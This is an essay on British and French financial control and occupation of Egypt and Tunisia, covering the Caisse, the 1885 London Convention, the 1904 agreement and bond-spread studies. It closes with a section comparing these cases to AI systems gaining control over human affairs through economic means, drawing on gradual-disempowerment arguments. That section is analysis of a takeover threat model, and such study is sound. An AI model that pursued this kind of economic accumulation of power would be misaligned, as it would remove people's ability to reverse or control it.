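After Tel el-Kebir, Britain kept an army in Egypt but neither annexed the country nor declared a protectorate. Egypt remained an Ottoman province with its own khedive and cabinet, and Britain had promised to leave. According to Hansard, Gladstone told the Commons in March 1885 that Britain had "no determinate or legal right of interference" there. He described the British as the Egyptian government's "natural advisers".

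### The financial adviser

Britain ended the Dual Control, which it had shared with France, and replaced the two controllers with one British official, the financial adviser. Auckland Colvin, the former British controller, was the first adviser, and Edgar Vincent succeeded him in the autumn of 1883. Cromer returned to Egypt as British consul-general at about the same time and stayed until 1907.

The British financial adviser attended cabinet meetings but ran no department. In practice, every financial decision needed his consent. *Modern Egypt* states that nobody ever defined his duties precisely, and that officials like him could "only advise". But if ministers kept rejecting the advice, the British government would be displeased and probably find a way to show it. Ministers had good reason to take this seriously because British troops were in the country.

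Almost every reform cost money, so the adviser had influence over every department. He also kept Cromer informed of ministers' plans. Cromer often preferred to have the adviser raise a matter, because ministers took advice more easily from an official in Egyptian service than from a foreign diplomat.

Egyptian ministers still headed the departments, usually with a senior British official below them. They kept some freedom where Britain chose not to intervene. In 1885, for example, Britain left the courts to Nubar Pasha. His government set up special commissions against brigandage, which tortured witnesses and imprisoned 700 or 800 people, often on very weak evidence. After about five years of complaints, Britain obtained the appointment of an English judicial adviser. The prime minister, Riaz Pasha, resigned soon afterwards, partly over the appointment.

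France governed Tunisia more openly. The French resident approved the bey's decrees and presided over the cabinet, according to a French report of 1890 that Cromer quotes.

The assembly's claim to vote on the budget, which had helped bring on the war, failed. A law of May 1883, prepared under Lord Dufferin, created a Legislative Council of thirty members, fourteen of them appointed by the government. The council could comment on the budget but not discuss the debt payments, and the government could ignore its comments. Sherif had offered the notables much the same right in January 1882. A larger Legislative Assembly could block new direct taxes, but it had to meet only once every two years.

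### Why the occupier needed the creditors' consent

Britain needed the other powers' agreement to change the Law of Liquidation, even though it could overrule an Egyptian minister. The revolt and the war had upset the budget on which that law depended. In 1882 the controllers estimated that Egypt needed a new loan of £8 million, and a rebellion in Sudan then strained its finances further.

The powers met in London in the summer of 1884. They all accepted the need for a loan, but Britain thought Egypt's land tax was too high and wanted to lower both the tax and the interest on the debt. France thought the tax was reasonable and saw no need to cut the interest. The Egyptian government's two delegates had to sit at a side table and could not take part in the discussion. The conference ended without an agreement.

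By March 1885 Egypt was close to bankruptcy. It owed banks £1,367,000 on 1 April, and Gladstone expected its ordinary payments that month to exceed its income by £309,000, for a total shortfall of £1,676,000.

When an MP suggested covering the immediate shortfall with something smaller than a permanent loan, the chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Childers, replied that the powers had unanimously condemned any use of the money held by the Caisse. According to Hansard, he said that Britain could not take it "without a violation of the public law". Although British troops occupied Cairo, where the Caisse had its offices, Britain still could not use the Caisse's money.

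Gladstone accepted this for practical reasons, arguing that if Britain acted against the wishes of the other powers, it would meet both open and hidden obstruction in everything it tried to do in Egypt.

### The London Convention

In the London Convention, signed on 18 March 1885, Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia guaranteed a loan that would raise up to £9 million in cash for Egypt. The sultan, as Egypt's sovereign, had to approve the loan.

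The guarantee made the loan far cheaper than any Ismail had obtained. Egypt received about 95 per cent of the bonds' face value of £9,424,000 and paid 3 per cent interest. In 1873 it had received at most 65 per cent, on bonds paying 7 per cent. The six powers guaranteed £315,000 a year, of which about £283,000 went to interest in the first year and £32,000 to repayment.

In return, Egypt accepted a ceiling on its administrative spending. According to Hansard, Childers told the Commons that the powers had fixed it at £5,237,000 a year, subject to some adjustments. This included up to £200,000 toward the cost of the British army of occupation. The powers also agreed that Egypt could extend its taxes to foreigners, which loosened one restriction of the capitulations.

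For two years the bondholders accepted a 5 per cent deduction from each coupon, so a payment of £4 fell to £3.80. If Egypt still needed the deduction after that, the khedive had to call an international commission like the one of 1880. Some MPs feared this would lead to international control of Egypt. Gladstone answered that the powers would have to negotiate the commission's authority first, and that guaranteeing a loan gave no country a right to interfere.

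Cromer worried about a second bankruptcy, which he thought would bring government by all the powers together. He considered that almost as bad as bankruptcy itself. For the next few years he and Vincent put off most reforms and concentrated on balancing the budget. According to *Modern Egypt*, they had virtually succeeded by 1888.

### Two pounds of tax for one pound of spending

Growing revenue did not give the government much more to spend, because the convention's rules divided any surplus. The Caisse first paid the creditors from the assigned revenue. If the unassigned revenue was too small to cover spending up to the ceiling, the Caisse made up the difference. It then kept half of the remainder and gave the other half to the government.

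Suppose the ceiling is £5.2 million and the unassigned revenue is £4.2 million, so the government needs another £1 million from the Caisse. It then collects an extra £200,000 in assigned taxes:

| £ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned revenue | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Paid to creditors | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Paid to the government to reach the ceiling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Surplus | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Government's half | 0.2 | 0.3 |

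Taxpayers have paid £200,000 more, but the government can spend only £100,000 more, so it has to raise £2 for every additional £1 it spends. The result is the same if the extra tax is unassigned, because the government then needs £200,000 less from the Caisse to reach the ceiling, and the surplus again rises by £200,000.

Under the original plan, the Caisse would use its half, the second pound, to pay off debt, which would save Egypt interest later. From 1888 it put the money into a reserve fund instead, until the fund reached E£2 million. The government could not use this money for schools or drains without the Caisse's permission.

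In 1892 Egypt's revenue exceeded its spending by E£769,000, yet the government had only E£179,000 at its disposal. The rule withholding half of the surplus accounts for about E£385,000 of the difference, so other rules must have withheld another E£206,000. One likely cause was the 1890 conversion of part of the debt to lower interest rates, because Egypt also had to leave the resulting savings with the Caisse.

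Raising the spending ceiling required a special decree. Treaty Series' *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France respecting Egypt and Morocco* (1905) lists several, including some that allowed more spending on sanitation in Cairo and on replacing the corvée, the forced labour that cleared the irrigation canals. The powers at first objected to paying to end the corvée, although ending it was one of the reforms that helped the peasants most.

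Cromer blamed the limits on French concern for the bondholders, but also on officials at the British Treasury. He argued that they remembered Ismail's overspending and wanted strict limits, without considering that British officials would now be working under them. He had a personal interest in this argument, since the limits restricted his plans, but Egypt's large unused reserves support it. By the 1890s the creditors were receiving their interest without difficulty, and the limits no longer did much to protect them.

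### The Dongola case

In March 1896 the British government suddenly decided to send the Egyptian army into Dongola, a province of northern Sudan that Egypt had lost in the rebellion. An Ethiopian army had just defeated the Italians at Adua, and Italy wanted Britain to create a diversion. Ministers in London knew that Egypt had large savings and expected it to pay for the campaign. According to Cromer, they had overlooked or forgotten that Egypt needed the Caisse's consent to spend the savings.

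The Egyptian government asked the Caisse for E£500,000 from the reserve fund. The decree of 1888 allowed the fund to pay for "extraordinary expenditure" with the Caisse's prior consent. The commissioners approved the grant by four votes to two. The French and Russian commissioners, who had voted against it, immediately sued the government in the mixed courts, as each commissioner had the right to do individually.

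On 8 June the court in Cairo ordered Egypt to repay the money. The government appealed, and the campaign continued. Egyptian troops under Sir Herbert Kitchener had beaten a Sudanese force the day before the ruling, and they occupied Dongola on 23 September. In early December the appeal court in Alexandria also found the grant illegal.

Cromer had expected to lose and had prepared for it. Four days after the ruling, Egypt repaid E£515,000. Britain later lent it £800,000, which more than covered the campaign's total cost of E£715,000.

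Cromer suspected the judges of political bias, but the British obeyed the ruling even though they occupied the country. The war continued because Britain lent Egypt money to replace what the court had ordered returned. France had gone to court partly to restrict British power in Egypt, but the loan put Egypt in debt to the British government.

### What Germany's support cost

Only the French and Russian commissioners had opposed the grant, so the German, Austrian and Italian commissioners must have voted with the British one. If the German commissioner had voted against it, the vote would have been tied three to three.

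Germany had few loans at stake in Egypt, so it could support or oppose Britain there with little risk. Bismarck used this freedom to win British consent to German colonies in Africa and elsewhere. By joining France, he could make it much harder for the British to balance Egypt's budget, though he could not drive them out of the country.

He was already doing this before the convention. In 1883 Adolf Lüderitz, a merchant from Bremen, bought the harbour of Angra Pequena in what is now Namibia, and in April 1884 Germany took his purchases under its protection. When the British authorities at the Cape made a competing claim nearby, the German ambassador in London, Count Münster, threatened to withdraw German support over Egypt. Gladstone's cabinet gave way.

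Despite Britain's concession in Africa, Germany sided with France at the London conference that summer. *Modern Egypt* says that all the powers except perhaps Italy were then working together against Britain. Bismarck went on to press Britain over New Guinea too.

The settlement of 1885 gave Germany a more permanent way to bargain with Britain by adding German and Russian seats to the four-member Caisse. Britain now needed the votes of at least three of the other five commissioners for a majority, and Germany's vote was valuable because France was usually hostile.

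### The agreement of 1904

Britain could escape this bargaining only by settling with France. By 1903 both governments wanted to end their colonial disputes. France wanted a free hand in Morocco, and Britain wanted one in Egypt. In the agreement of 8 April 1904, each promised not to obstruct the other. France also promised to stop asking when the British occupation would end, and it accepted a new decree on the Egyptian debt.

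Alfred Milner, a former British official in Egypt, had long argued for such a change. He wrote that once the creditors had been paid, the rest of the money "ought simply to be handed over to the Egyptian Government". Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, quoted Milner when he explained the agreement in his despatch of April 1904.

The decree largely put this into practice. It repealed more than forty earlier decrees and abolished the spending ceiling and the division of surpluses. The Caisse would now receive the land tax from almost every province and use it to pay the bondholders. Once it had enough for the year, officials would send the rest straight to the finance ministry. The commissioners no longer had any say in how the government spent its money.

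The bondholders kept several protections. Egypt could not reduce the pledged land tax below E£4 million a year without the powers' consent, and this minimum was well above the roughly £3.4 million that the whole debt cost by 1906. The Caisse kept a reserve of E£1.8 million and E£500,000 in working cash. The decree, as printed in the Treaty Series, still allowed any single commissioner to sue if the government broke its terms.

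The Caisse had to hand over the rest of its reserves, usually estimated at about £10 million. The Spectator counted more than £5.5 million in just the fund that held the savings from the debt conversions. The government badly needed some of this money for the railways, which the international board of 1876 had been running. Cromer thought the agreement had come just in time to prevent a breakdown. The government approved £3 million for the railways and had spent more than half of it by the end of 1906.

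Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy also accepted the decree and, according to Hansard, promised not to ask for an end to the occupation. Germany therefore had much less to bargain with in Egypt. The Caisse was to continue until Egypt had paid off the debts it served. That August, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that this could not happen before July 1912.

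## How far debt explains the two occupations

Egypt and Tunisia were both paying their bondholders when Britain and France invaded, so neither invasion was meant to collect an unpaid debt. France's rivalry with Italy explains the timing of the Tunisian invasion fairly well. Britain's motives in Egypt are harder to establish. Historians disagree about whether Britain was defending the Suez Canal or its investments, and about whether ministers in London or officials in Cairo did more to bring on the war.

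### The strategic explanation

Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued for a strategic explanation in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961). According to The Victorian Web's summary of the book, neither Conservatives nor Liberals wanted to rule Egypt. British governments since Palmerston's time had relied on trade, loans and advice to strengthen the Ottoman Empire and keep its rulers friendly. The Indian revolt of 1857 had reminded them how dangerous direct rule could be. Robinson and Gallagher wrote that Disraeli and Salisbury "had not the least ambition to turn Egypt into another India".

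The policy failed because it weakened the rulers it relied on. A khedive could govern as long as landowners, officers and religious leaders accepted him. Financial control turned these groups against the government, and Tewfik also owed his throne to Britain and France. Robinson and Gallagher thought that by 1881 Egypt was close to anarchy, and that Britain occupied it because no British government would risk the main route to India.

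On this account, debt caused the crisis, since financial control provoked the revolt, but Britain invaded because of the canal rather than the debt.

The evidence for anarchy is thin. Malet described Egypt as perfectly quiet in February 1882, and the peasants were paying lower taxes than before. In *The ‘Men on the Spot’ and the English Occupation of Egypt*, Schölch (1976) complains of many factual errors about Egypt's internal affairs in Robinson and Gallagher's book and in two books that followed it.

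There is also little sign of an immediate danger to the canal. The British fleet attacked Alexandria in July, and British troops seized the canal only in August, when they needed it as a route to Cairo. Five years earlier, Gladstone had played down the canal's importance in print. Schölch quotes his reminder that "there is a route to India round the Cape of Good Hope", and his view that the longer voyage would hardly decide the fate of the Indian empire. But Gladstone was in opposition then. As prime minister, he might reasonably have worried about who would control the canal in ten years' time, even if nobody was threatening it that summer.

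### Interests in Britain

In *The Victorians and Africa* (1986), Hopkins argues that the causes of the occupation of Egypt lay in Britain rather than in Egypt. He denies that Britain went in reluctantly to save the canal from disorder, or that France drew it in. British interests in Egypt were large and growing, and he points out that both Conservative and Liberal governments had defended them since the bankruptcy of 1876.

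Events support Hopkins on this continuity. A Conservative government pressed for payment of the coupon in 1878 and helped remove Ismail in 1879, and a Liberal one opposed the Chamber's claim to vote on the budget in 1882. His argument about France is weaker, at least for January 1882, when Gambetta's objections moved Granville away from a compromise.

In *British Imperialism*, Hopkins (1988) sets out the wider theory he developed with P. J. Cain. They use the term "gentlemanly capitalism" for an alliance of landowners, bankers and merchants, based in London and the south-east, who had more influence on British policy abroad than northern manufacturers did. The theory does not need a conspiracy, because bankers lived near ministers, mixed with them socially and told them openly what they wanted. Goschen's career fits the theory well, since he was a banker and an MP before he negotiated for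 the bondholders in Cairo. Hopkins thinks financial commitments explain what Britain did in Egypt and South Africa, and that crises on distant frontiers were mostly symptoms of imperialism.

Britain left other important debtors alone, which is a difficulty for this theory. British investors had put a lot of money into Argentina and Brazil, and both had financial crises in the 1890s. Hopkins explains that their ruling classes accepted the rules of international finance and changed their policies to restore their credit. By that standard Egypt should have been safe too, since its new ministry had promised to respect the debt.

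Hopkins's explanation could still be right if British investors wanted to control the whole Egyptian budget as well as receive their interest payments. Colvin had argued something similar, because he regarded all of Egypt's revenue as security for the debt.

Schölch cites a narrower economic theory from a 1964 article by Mahmoud Issa, who thought Britain occupied Egypt to turn it into a cotton plantation for the Lancashire mills. But British mills could already buy Egyptian cotton, and the landowners in the Chamber had every reason to keep selling it. Their main demands were about the budget and the choice of ministers.

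France also had investors in Egypt, yet in July 1882 its parliament would not pay for even a small force to guard the canal. If the bondholders' interests had been enough to cause an invasion, France should have been willing to join it. Britain had a larger stake in the long-term bonds, but it also owned most of the ships that used the canal and depended on the route to India. France had Germany on its border and was reluctant to send soldiers overseas. The comparison does not rule out a financial motive, but it suggests that British ministers also needed a strategic one before they would fight alone.

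### Gladstone's own bonds

Gladstone himself owned Egyptian bonds. Following the historian Niall Ferguson, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005) describe him in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* as a large investor in them. They also count him among the creditors whose persuasion they consider critical to the British takeover.

He therefore stood to gain if British control raised the price of Egyptian bonds. Showing that this influenced him would require a decision that he made differently from colleagues who owned no such bonds, and Mitchener and Weidenmier do not offer one. Their account of Egyptian politics is also unreliable in places. The sultan deposed Ismail in 1879 under British and French pressure and appointed Tewfik the same day, but they write that Egyptian nationalists deposed Ismail and that a new ruler came to power two years later.

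### The officials in Cairo

Some historians put more weight on the men in Egypt at the time. Agatha Ramm emphasised Malet and Admiral Seymour, who commanded the fleet at Alexandria. Schölch answers that she overlooked the financial interests and Colvin, whom he calls the driving force behind Malet. He considers Malet too weak to have had a policy of his own.

Colvin could influence opinion in Britain directly because he was also the Egyptian correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper. Schölch quotes Colvin's entry in the *Dictionary of National Biography*, which credits him with having "forced the reluctant hands of Gladstone's government". The entry's writer meant this as praise and may have exaggerated Colvin's influence.

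Malet's dispatches also misled London. On 17 May 1882 he assured Granville that the Chamber and the nation wanted an end to the military despotism that was terrorising them. On 17 October, a month after Tel el-Kebir, he described Urabi as "the acknowledged leader of the people against armed Christian intervention". Both statements could be true if the invasion had rallied Egyptians to Urabi. But Malet had reported in January that the Joint Note had united the Chamber with the army, so he had reason to doubt that civilians would welcome a foreign attack.

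Officials in Cairo could influence what ministers believed, but they could not send an army, and the Joint Note came from Paris rather than from them. They had the most influence over the budget, where Colvin's objections made a fairly modest constitutional claim look like a threat to the whole debt settlement.

The two governments' public statements do not settle why they occupied Egypt and Tunisia. Thomas and Toye (2015), in *Arguing about Intervention*, find that Gladstone's ministers in 1882, like French ministers over Tunisia the year before, said they were restoring order and upholding better government. Neither government spoke openly of imperial domination, so their speeches would probably have been much the same whether ministers cared most about the canal, the bonds or their own prestige.

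Debt explains the Egyptian crisis better than it explains the decision to invade. The quarrel of 1882 was about who controlled the budget, and without the debt there would have been no controllers to defend. But British governments had refused for decades to fight for bondholders, and the Suez Canal is the most obvious reason they treated Egypt differently.

### Defaulters that kept their independence

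The history of other debtors gives a broader test. Mitchener and Weidenmier count 43 defaults by 25 states between 1870 and 1913. Their count includes a few cases, such as Serbia in 1895 and Morocco in 1903, in which the debtor rescheduled its loans before openly defaulting.

Foreign governments responded to 12 of the 43 defaults with what Mitchener and Weidenmier call "supersanctions", meaning military pressure or foreign control of the debtor's finances. In another six cases, private creditors took assets such as railways or land. Each of the 12 supersanctions affected a different state, and by 1913 only three of these states, Tunisia, Egypt and Morocco, had come under the lasting rule of a European power. These three made up 12 per cent of all the states that defaulted.

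Sixteen of the 25 defaulters were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none of them became a European colony. Honduras stopped paying in 1873 and did not resume until 1927, yet it appears on neither list of sanctions. Peru remained independent, though it gave its bondholders the state railways for 66 years, five million acres of public land and two million tons of guano, a valuable fertiliser.

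Venezuela had a harsher experience. It stopped paying its debts in 1898, during a revolution in which foreigners also lost property. In late 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded its ports and seized customs houses, and German ships bombarded a fort. Venezuela agreed to arbitration in February 1903, and the three powers took none of its territory.

The United States did not want European navies to return. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt announced that it would itself intervene in the region if states there failed to pay their debts or keep order. From 1905 American officials ran the customs houses of the Dominican Republic. The policy gave European creditors some of what they wanted but reduced the debtors' independence.

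Two European states, Greece and Serbia, also came under financial control. Greece lost a war against the Ottoman Empire in 1897, and the following year an international commission took charge of revenues to pay old creditors and the war indemnity. Germany led the negotiations. Control did not stop Greece from arming. According to Mitchener and Weidenmier, it spent 194 million drachmas on its military between 1905 and 1911 and another 411 million on the Balkan wars, and its territory grew by 68 per cent. In Egypt, by contrast, cuts to the army had helped provoke the revolts of 1881. Serbia's creditors had less power over its finances than creditors had elsewhere.

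### Three Ottoman debtors

The Ottoman Empire is the closest comparison, because its government had much in common with those of the two provinces. Nabli compares the three debtors from the 1850s to the 1880s, using new estimates of their total output to measure the burden of debt. He finds that trade and tax revenue strongly influenced how severe each crisis was, and that the three countries resolved them in very different ways.

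In 1881 the sultan accepted a debt council on which bondholders from several countries had seats. Until the First World War the council collected the revenues he had pledged, and no creditor state took over his government. The capitulations applied in all three places, and all three had borrowed in London and Paris, so neither fact can explain why the outcomes differed.

The sultan's position differed in that several great powers wanted to prevent any one of them from controlling Constantinople. They were less protective of his outlying lands, such as Cyprus, Tunisia and Egypt.

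### Morocco

Morocco's case is much closer to Egypt's and Tunisia's. Orient XXI's *When France Used the Public Debt to Colonise Morocco* describes a long trade deficit and a growing number of people under European protection who paid no tax. A tax reform urged by a British envoy then replaced the traditional Islamic taxes with a tax on planted land. The change met such wide opposition that the sultan could no longer collect direct taxes.

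In June 1904 a banking group led by the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas lent Morocco 62.5 million francs. The sultan received 10.5 million, or 17 per cent, and the rest went on earlier loans and the costs of the issue. A new agency immediately began to collect customs revenue for the creditors. After a loan of 101 million francs in 1910, the agency took all the customs and city taxes of Casablanca and organised police forces across the country, whereas Tunisia's commission had never commanded any armed force. Morocco became a French protectorate in 1912.

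Morocco's debt was small relative to the country's annual output, at 10 per cent in 1904 and 35 per cent in 1912, but the sultan could tax very little of that output. The debt equalled between 10 and 16 years of his tax revenue, and interest and repayments took about 40 per cent of that revenue each year. This is close to the 41 per cent that Egypt's creditors received under the Law of Liquidation.

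Orient XXI treats the debt as the means by which France acquired Morocco. The dates suggest that diplomacy mattered at least as much. In 1903 the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, could not get the banks to agree on a large loan, and Morocco borrowed from Britain and Spain instead. In April 1904 Britain, France's main rival in Morocco, promised not to obstruct it there. The big French loan came two months later and gave France the lead in Moroccan finance.

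### What separates the cases

A state's debt relative to its revenue is a poor guide to whether it lost its independence. Egypt's debt in 1876 was about 8.5 times its expected yearly revenue (£89 million against £10.5 million). Tunisia's was about 9.6 times after the settlement of 1870 (125 million francs against 13 million). Both ratios were well above the average of about five for the large sample of borrowers between 1880 and 1913 in *The Empire Effect* (Ferguson and Schularick, 2006). But some independent states in that sample owed as much as 24 times their revenue.

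Failure to pay does not explain the difference either. Honduras stayed in default for half a century without being invaded, while Tunisia and Egypt were paying when foreign troops arrived. Military weakness made an occupation possible, but Venezuela and Greece were weak too. The difference depends more on whether one creditor state had a strong strategic interest in the country and whether its rivals were willing and able to stop it.

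| Debtor | State with a dominant interest | Position of its rivals | Outcome by 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | France, because of Algeria | Britain and Germany gave way in 1878; Italy objected but could not prevent it | French protectorate, 1881 |
| Egypt | Britain, because of the route to India | France would not fight in 1882 and accepted British control in 1904 | British occupation, 1882 |
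| Morocco | France, because of Algeria | Britain gave way in 1904 | French protectorate, 1912 |
| Ottoman Empire | None | Several powers blocked one another | Independent |
| Greece | None | Several powers shared control | Independent, with more territory |
| Dominican Republic | United States | The United States kept European powers out | Independent, with American control of customs |

Mitchener and Weidenmier also find, for sanctions in general, that governments usually imposed them where the defaulter had strategic or military importance to a creditor state. A debt gave that state a legal claim and a reason to send officials, but the state already had other interests in the country.

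Britain consented to the French takeovers of Tunisia and Morocco in advance. In 1881, British opinion was fairly relaxed about French expansion as long as it stopped short of the Suez Canal. Tunçer quotes *The Economist*, which wrote in April of that year that it did not matter to Britain who ruled the southern shore of the Mediterranean "so long as Egypt is let alone". Britain occupied Egypt without a similar agreement from France, and the French used the debt commission against Britain for the next 22 years.

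Only three countries in the sample came under European rule, all in North Africa. They were Muslim states with weak armies and valuable locations, where Europeans held legal privileges. With so few cases, nobody can measure how much each condition mattered.

### Whether the commissions helped or hindered colonisation

Tunçer argues that the debt commissions in Tunisia and Egypt became obstacles to empire, whereas an older school of historians treated such commissions as its tools. Each commission gave several European states a say in the debtor's finances, which kept any one of them from taking control. It also brought together groups of creditors with conflicting interests and gave them no good way to settle their disputes. In his view, bondholders therefore never fully trusted the commissions, and the two countries' credit recovered only after France and Britain had taken over.

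The Tunisian case supports the part of this argument about rival powers. The commission helped to restrain Italy in 1871, and France later had to guarantee Tunisia's debt to get rid of the commission.

The argument fits Egypt less well before 1882, because Britain was not yet trying to take the country. The Caisse became an obstacle to British rule mainly after the occupation.

The older view is right about the effect on local rulers. Within three years, European officials in Egypt went from receiving pledged taxes to holding a veto in the cabinet. A commission could therefore weaken a ruler while preventing any one European state from replacing him.

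Tunçer himself points out that shared control did not always fail. He thinks it succeeded in the Ottoman Empire partly because the debt council included bondholders from several countries. So disputes between creditors cannot be the whole reason financial control gave way to occupation in Tunisia and Egypt.

### When investors regained confidence

Tunçer's evidence on credit comes from bond spreads. He shows that both countries' spreads fell substantially around the time of the occupations, but they had already fallen a good deal before foreign troops arrived.

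In Tunisia, the yield on the new bonds had dropped from 19 to 11 per cent by June 1873, eight years before the French invasion. Tunçer also describes a gradual recovery between 1872 and 1876. The recovery began to weaken after the Ottoman default of 1875, so the commission had restored some confidence, but it remained fragile.

Villiers-Stuart told the Commons that Egyptian bonds were priced at 82, which implies a yield of 4/82, or 4.9 per cent. That was roughly 1.9 percentage points more than safe British bonds, which yielded about 3 per cent. He credited the recovery in the Egyptian price to European control, which began well before the occupation.

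Ferguson and Schularick put Egypt's spread at 5 points in 1880, 2.7 in 1882 and about 1.3 by the end of the decade. So 2.3 points of the 3.7-point fall had happened by 1882, but their figure for that year does not show how much came before the British army reached Cairo in September. The Law of Liquidation of July 1880 must account for part of the fall. Investors already had some confidence before the occupation, which probably added to it.

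### Borrowing inside the British Empire

To find out whether British rule in general made borrowing cheaper, Ferguson and Schularick collected yields on London bonds for 57 countries and colonies from 1880 to 1913. Colonies paid 3.9 per cent on average and independent states 6.3 per cent. Colonies might have paid less because they had sounder finances or more trade, so Ferguson and Schularick compared borrowers with similar debts, budget deficits, exports, currency policies and records of default.

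Their main estimate, from 1,294 observations, was that belonging to the empire lowered the yield by about 1 percentage point. Among poorer countries the discount was more than 1.8 points. When they measured the burden of debt by yearly payments instead of the total owed, the discount was 0.8 points. They think investors trusted British-run governments to follow cautious policies and British law to enforce contracts.

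The estimate mostly compares different places. Only three borrowers in the sample came under British rule during the period: Egypt in 1882, and the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, two Boer republics in southern Africa, in 1900. Something else about the colonies could therefore explain part of the discount. Ferguson and Schularick tested several possibilities, such as climate and distance from Britain, and still found an effect.

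Flandreau, Zumer and colleagues accept in *Black Man's Burden* (2008) that empire mattered, but argue that a single average discount is the wrong way to measure its effect. In their view, British rule changed how investors judged a borrower. Once investors expected Britain to back a colony, they had much less reason to examine the colony's own accounts.

Suppose an independent state pays a spread of 0.5 points plus 0.4 points for each year's revenue it owes. A state owing two years' revenue pays 1.3 points, and a state owing ten pays 4.5. If investors lend to any colony at 0.5 points whatever its debts, British rule saves the first state 0.8 points and the second 4. The average saving of 2.4 points is too high for the first state and too low for the second.

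The Boer republics fit this criticism well. According to Ferguson and Schularick, their debts rose from about one year's revenue to more than five after the British conquest, yet their spread fell from between 2 and 3 points to about 0.2. The Egyptian case is less clear. Mitchener and Weidenmier report that Egypt's ratio of debt to tax revenue fell from 10 to 5 in the decade or so after the settlement, so investors had reason to charge less even if they ignored the British garrison.

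Accominotti, Flandreau and Rezzik later developed the criticism using *The Global Finance database*, which covers 18 sovereign countries and 15 British colonies. Their sample is smaller than Ferguson and Schularick's, but the two teams disagree mainly about method. Recent work on a related question shows how much method can matter with data from this period. In *Re-examining democratization's impact on foreign borrowing costs*, Funke, Ho and Tsang retested the link between democracy and borrowing costs on two existing datasets. They found an effect similar in size to the original but too uncertain to rely on with one, and almost no effect with the other.

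### What sanctions did for creditors

Mitchener and Weidenmier asked what happened to a defaulter's credit after foreign governments sent gunboats or took control of its finances. They used the prices of new loans to estimate how likely investors thought a default was. If R is the yearly return promised on the bond, S the return on a safe British bond and p the chance of losing everything, an investor who only wants to match the safe return will accept the bond when:

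R(1 − p) − 100p = S

This gives p = (R − S)/(R + 100). A bond that promises 7.5 per cent when safe bonds pay 3 implies a risk of 4.5/107.5, or 4.2 per cent. If the promised return falls to 3.6 per cent, the risk falls to 0.6 per cent.

Across five countries, the average estimate fell from 4.3 to 1.6 per cent after the sanctions, and Egypt's fell from 4.4 to 0.6. The Egyptian result comes from only six loans, four before the sanctions and two after. If one of the later two was the 1885 loan, its price mostly reflected the credit of the six powers that guaranteed it.

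Mitchener and Weidenmier also compared spreads on bonds already in the market. The seven countries listed had an average spread of 13.5 points before sanctions and 5.0 afterwards. (The averages printed in the working paper are 16.0 and 4.0, which do not match the figures for the individual countries.) Spreads fell worldwide in these years, so they subtracted the spread of Chile, which had paid its debts reliably. This made the fall smaller, but it remained statistically significant.

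Countries in Mitchener and Weidenmier's sample were in default for almost half of the time before sanctions and almost none of the time afterwards. The published version, *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (2010), adds that sanctioned governments managed their budgets more strictly. Asset seizures by private creditors worked much less well, and three of the six countries subjected to them defaulted again within ten years.

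Financial control harmed the debtor in ways besides the loss of sovereignty. In a separate analysis of trade between pairs of countries, Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that Egypt's trade was 42 to 47 per cent lower under British financial control than it would otherwise have been. They suggest this was because the government could no longer borrow to import luxuries, or because merchants smuggled more to avoid better tax collectors. Neither explanation seems enough to account for so large a fall, so the estimate may also reflect other changes in Egypt's trade.

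For Egypt, the study cannot separate the effect of financial control from that of the army. It dates control from 1881, which puts the Caisse and the first Dual Control in the period before sanctions and nearly the whole British occupation in the period after them. The other countries help to fill this gap, because Greece and the Ottoman Empire had foreign financial control without a foreign occupation:

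| Debtor | Spread before sanctions (points) | Spread under sanctions (points) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 5.63 | 1.60 | 72% |
| Ottoman Empire | 6.86 | 1.80 | 74% |
| Greece | 16.87 | 7.64 | 55% |

The Ottoman bond spread fell by about the same proportion as Egypt's, although no creditor state had an army in Constantinople. An effective debt council could apparently give bondholders most of the security they wanted. Britain therefore did not need to occupy Egypt to make Egyptian bonds safe, provided that Egyptians would accept foreign control of their revenue without an army to enforce it.

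## What the two cases suggest about AI gaining power by economic means

Europeans controlled much of the Egyptian and Tunisian governments' money years before European armies arrived. Some researchers think AI systems could also gain control over human affairs through work, trade and ownership, without attacking anyone. This would be an AI takeover if people could no longer reverse it.

Nobody seems to have used the Egyptian or Tunisian debts to make this argument. Writers on AI more often cite conquests such as Cortés's in Mexico, or the East India Company, a trading firm that came to have its own army and collect taxes in India. *al-Mamluk Takeover* discusses Egypt, but it is about the slave soldiers who overthrew their rulers there in the thirteenth century.

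The closest comparison involving debt is *AI's debt colony* (2026), a blog post about the Welsers, a German banking family. In 1528 Emperor Charles V let them colonise Venezuela in return for debts he could not repay. They sold the settlers food, horses and arms on credit, and within months the whole population owed them money. But the Welsers ran the colony themselves, while the creditors of Egypt and Tunisia worked through a local ruler. No AI research therefore supports a comparison between AI and the debt commissions, so the comparison has to rest on how well each step matches.

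### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Firms need workers, and what workers buy with their wages largely determines what firms produce. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.

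If AI did most of this work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and people would have less influence over what the economy produced. Governments could live on taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. Nobody has to plan this, because companies adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, and governments adopt it to keep up with their rivals. A state could share the profits with its citizens, but they would then depend on it for their income and would have lost the bargaining power of taxpayers.

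Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Absolute disempowerment would be worse, because AI operations would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford basic needs. Egypt after 1880 was closer to relative disempowerment. Peasants paid lower taxes and were flogged less often, but their government had lost control of its budget.

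The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that people could lose power to AI even if they still owned the companies, land and machines. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of Europe's wealth and dominated its politics, but the fastest growth came in factories and railways, many of which belonged to other people.

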